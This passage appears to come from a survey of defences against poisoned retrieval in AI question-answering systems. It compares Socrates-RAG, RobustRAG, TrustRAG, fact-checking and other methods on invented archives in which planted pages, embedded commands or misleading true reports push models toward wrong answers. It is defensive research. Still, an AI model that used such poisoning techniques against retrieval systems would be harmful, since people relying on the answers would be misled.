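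| Query expansion | 24 of 24 | 14 of 24 | 1 |
| RobustRAG | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 48 |
| TrustRAG | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 24 |

Socrates-RAG did better than query expansion in eight cases and worse in one, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time (*p* = 0.039). The whole gain came from cases that needed two records. In most of its wins, Socrates-RAG searched for the archive or rule it found in the first record, while query expansion kept using broad terms and found more planted pages. In the one loss, Socrates-RAG repeated its first search.

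RobustRAG and TrustRAG both scored zero, but neither had the official record or could search for it, so their scores don't show that the methods are useless. RobustRAG gave a wrong answer every time because the planted pages agreed with one another, while TrustRAG abstained in half the cases. Abstaining is the best possible result without the record or any prior knowledge.

Zhao and colleagues express the expected gain as a formula. If a system answers correctly with probability *r* once it has the decisive record, and abstains without it, then

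gain = *r* × [P(Socrates-RAG finds the record) − P(query expansion finds it)]

In the test, each method gave one correct answer for every record it recovered, so *r* was effectively 1 and the gain was 45/48 − 38/48, or 14.6 percentage points. In practice, *r* would be lower, because real documents rarely settle a question as clearly as an official record in an invented archive.

Socrates-RAG fails if the decisive document doesn't exist, if the search can't find it, or if finding it takes more than two searches. It also has little advantage when an ordinary search already returns the right clue. In an early set of 12 cases where the starting documents gave exact record numbers, it solved 12 and query expansion solved 11. An attacker who anticipated the premise could plant pages for that search too, but the study didn't test this. The rule for releasing an answer may also be hard to apply to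 other subjects, because it checks for an official final record, which medical and political questions seldom have.

### Fact-checking what the system retrieves

*Attacks by Content*, a position paper by Michael Schlichtkrull, proposes that AI agents check the information they retrieve the way human fact-checkers do. The agent would choose which claims are worth checking, gather independent evidence about them, assess who published them, decide what to believe, and explain the decision to the user. Choosing claims first limits the extra work, since low-stakes claims may not justify another search.

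The paper tests whether the results of such checks would help. Nineteen models read 60 invented documents about subjects such as charities, finance and health, and decided whether to include each in a summary for a user. Without protection, they included about 88% of the documents on average. This fell to 39% with a sentence refuting the document, 15% with a critical description of the source instead, and 5% with both.

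These results show that models can use good warnings, but the refutations and source descriptions were written in advance, so the experiment did not test whether an agent could produce them. The best fact-checking systems cited in the paper judged only 60–65% of real claims correctly. All 60 documents were attacks, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score.

Misleading passages that are true will pass a fact-check. An independent source would confirm both Ardenol reports, and more thorough checking would only make the misleading evidence look more trustworthy.

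Checking the final conclusion is more useful because it changes what the agent searches for. To check whether Ardenol prevents migraine in adults, the agent has to look for studies of adults, and may find the large trial. The same approach could expose a false order of events built from true reports about the *Charlie Hebdo* attack. But an answer that only repeats the two true reports would still pass, so the agent would also have to check what a user is likely to conclude from the answer.

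The independence of the sources also matters, because an agent that searches the same collection again may find only more planted passages. Questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, may have no correct answer.

Source criticism can help even when every statement is true, provided the agent treats the source as a reason to search further and not as grounds for rejecting a passage. If the maker of Ardenol published both favourable reports, for example, the agent has good reason to look for results that the company left out.

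### Comparing the defences

The table compares the assumptions and drawbacks of each defence. Changes in accuracy are relative to standard RAG on questions with no attack. They come from different models and question sets, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Defence | What it needs | Language model calls | Change in accuracy without an attack | Text used in attack tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
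| RobustRAG | More useful passages than planted ones | 11 for ten passages | +3 to −7 points in its own tests | False text, commands |
| PRA-RAG | Mostly clean combinations with distinct embeddings | 1, plus embeddings | −1 to −14 points | False text, text that provokes refusals |
| TrustRAG | Planted texts that are alike, or a model that knows the answer | 3 | 0 to +11 points in its own tests | False text, commands |
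| GRADA | Few planted passages, unlike the honest ones | 1 | +5 to −14 points | False text, commands |
| EvoTrustRAG | A visible conflict and an honest alternative | 5 to analyse a conflict | Not reported; 17% of conflict questions unanswered | False text; real updates tested separately |
| Socrates-RAG | A decisive document within two searches | 3 | Not measured | False text |
| Fact-checking | Independent sources | Not measured | Not measured | Invented documents |

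A defence's original tests may understate its drawbacks. When Zhou, Lee and colleagues ran RobustRAG with GPT-4o and no attack, accuracy fell by 25 to 31 points on three question sets. Reading passages separately reduces accuracy more for a strong model that can combine them. TrustRAG looked harmless in its original tests, but later tests showed that it could remove most of the honest passages.

The number of calls is also an imperfect measure of how much time and computation a defence needs. RobustRAG's separate prompts are short and can run at the same time, so in the RobustRAG paper's tests it took only 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as standard RAG. Socrates-RAG and query expansion each made three calls per question, but Socrates-RAG generated 1.8 times as much text and took about 25 seconds, compared with 16 for query expansion.

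None of the attacks tested in the table used only true text. EvoTrustRAG comes closest because its real updates include accurate older facts, but nobody planted those facts to mislead. The defences tested on largely true text are simpler: balanced selection for contested questions, the Grounded Monitor for suggestive fragments, and the instruction to use only applicable passages.

An operator who wants to search for missing evidence also has to decide when to do it. Searching after every question requires many extra searches, but searching only when the retrieved documents contradict each other would miss the Ardenol set. Joren and colleagues' sufficiency rating could trigger the search instead, but it would miss a set in which one small, favourable trial seems to settle the question. For high-stakes subjects such as medicine, searching every time may therefore be worthwhile.
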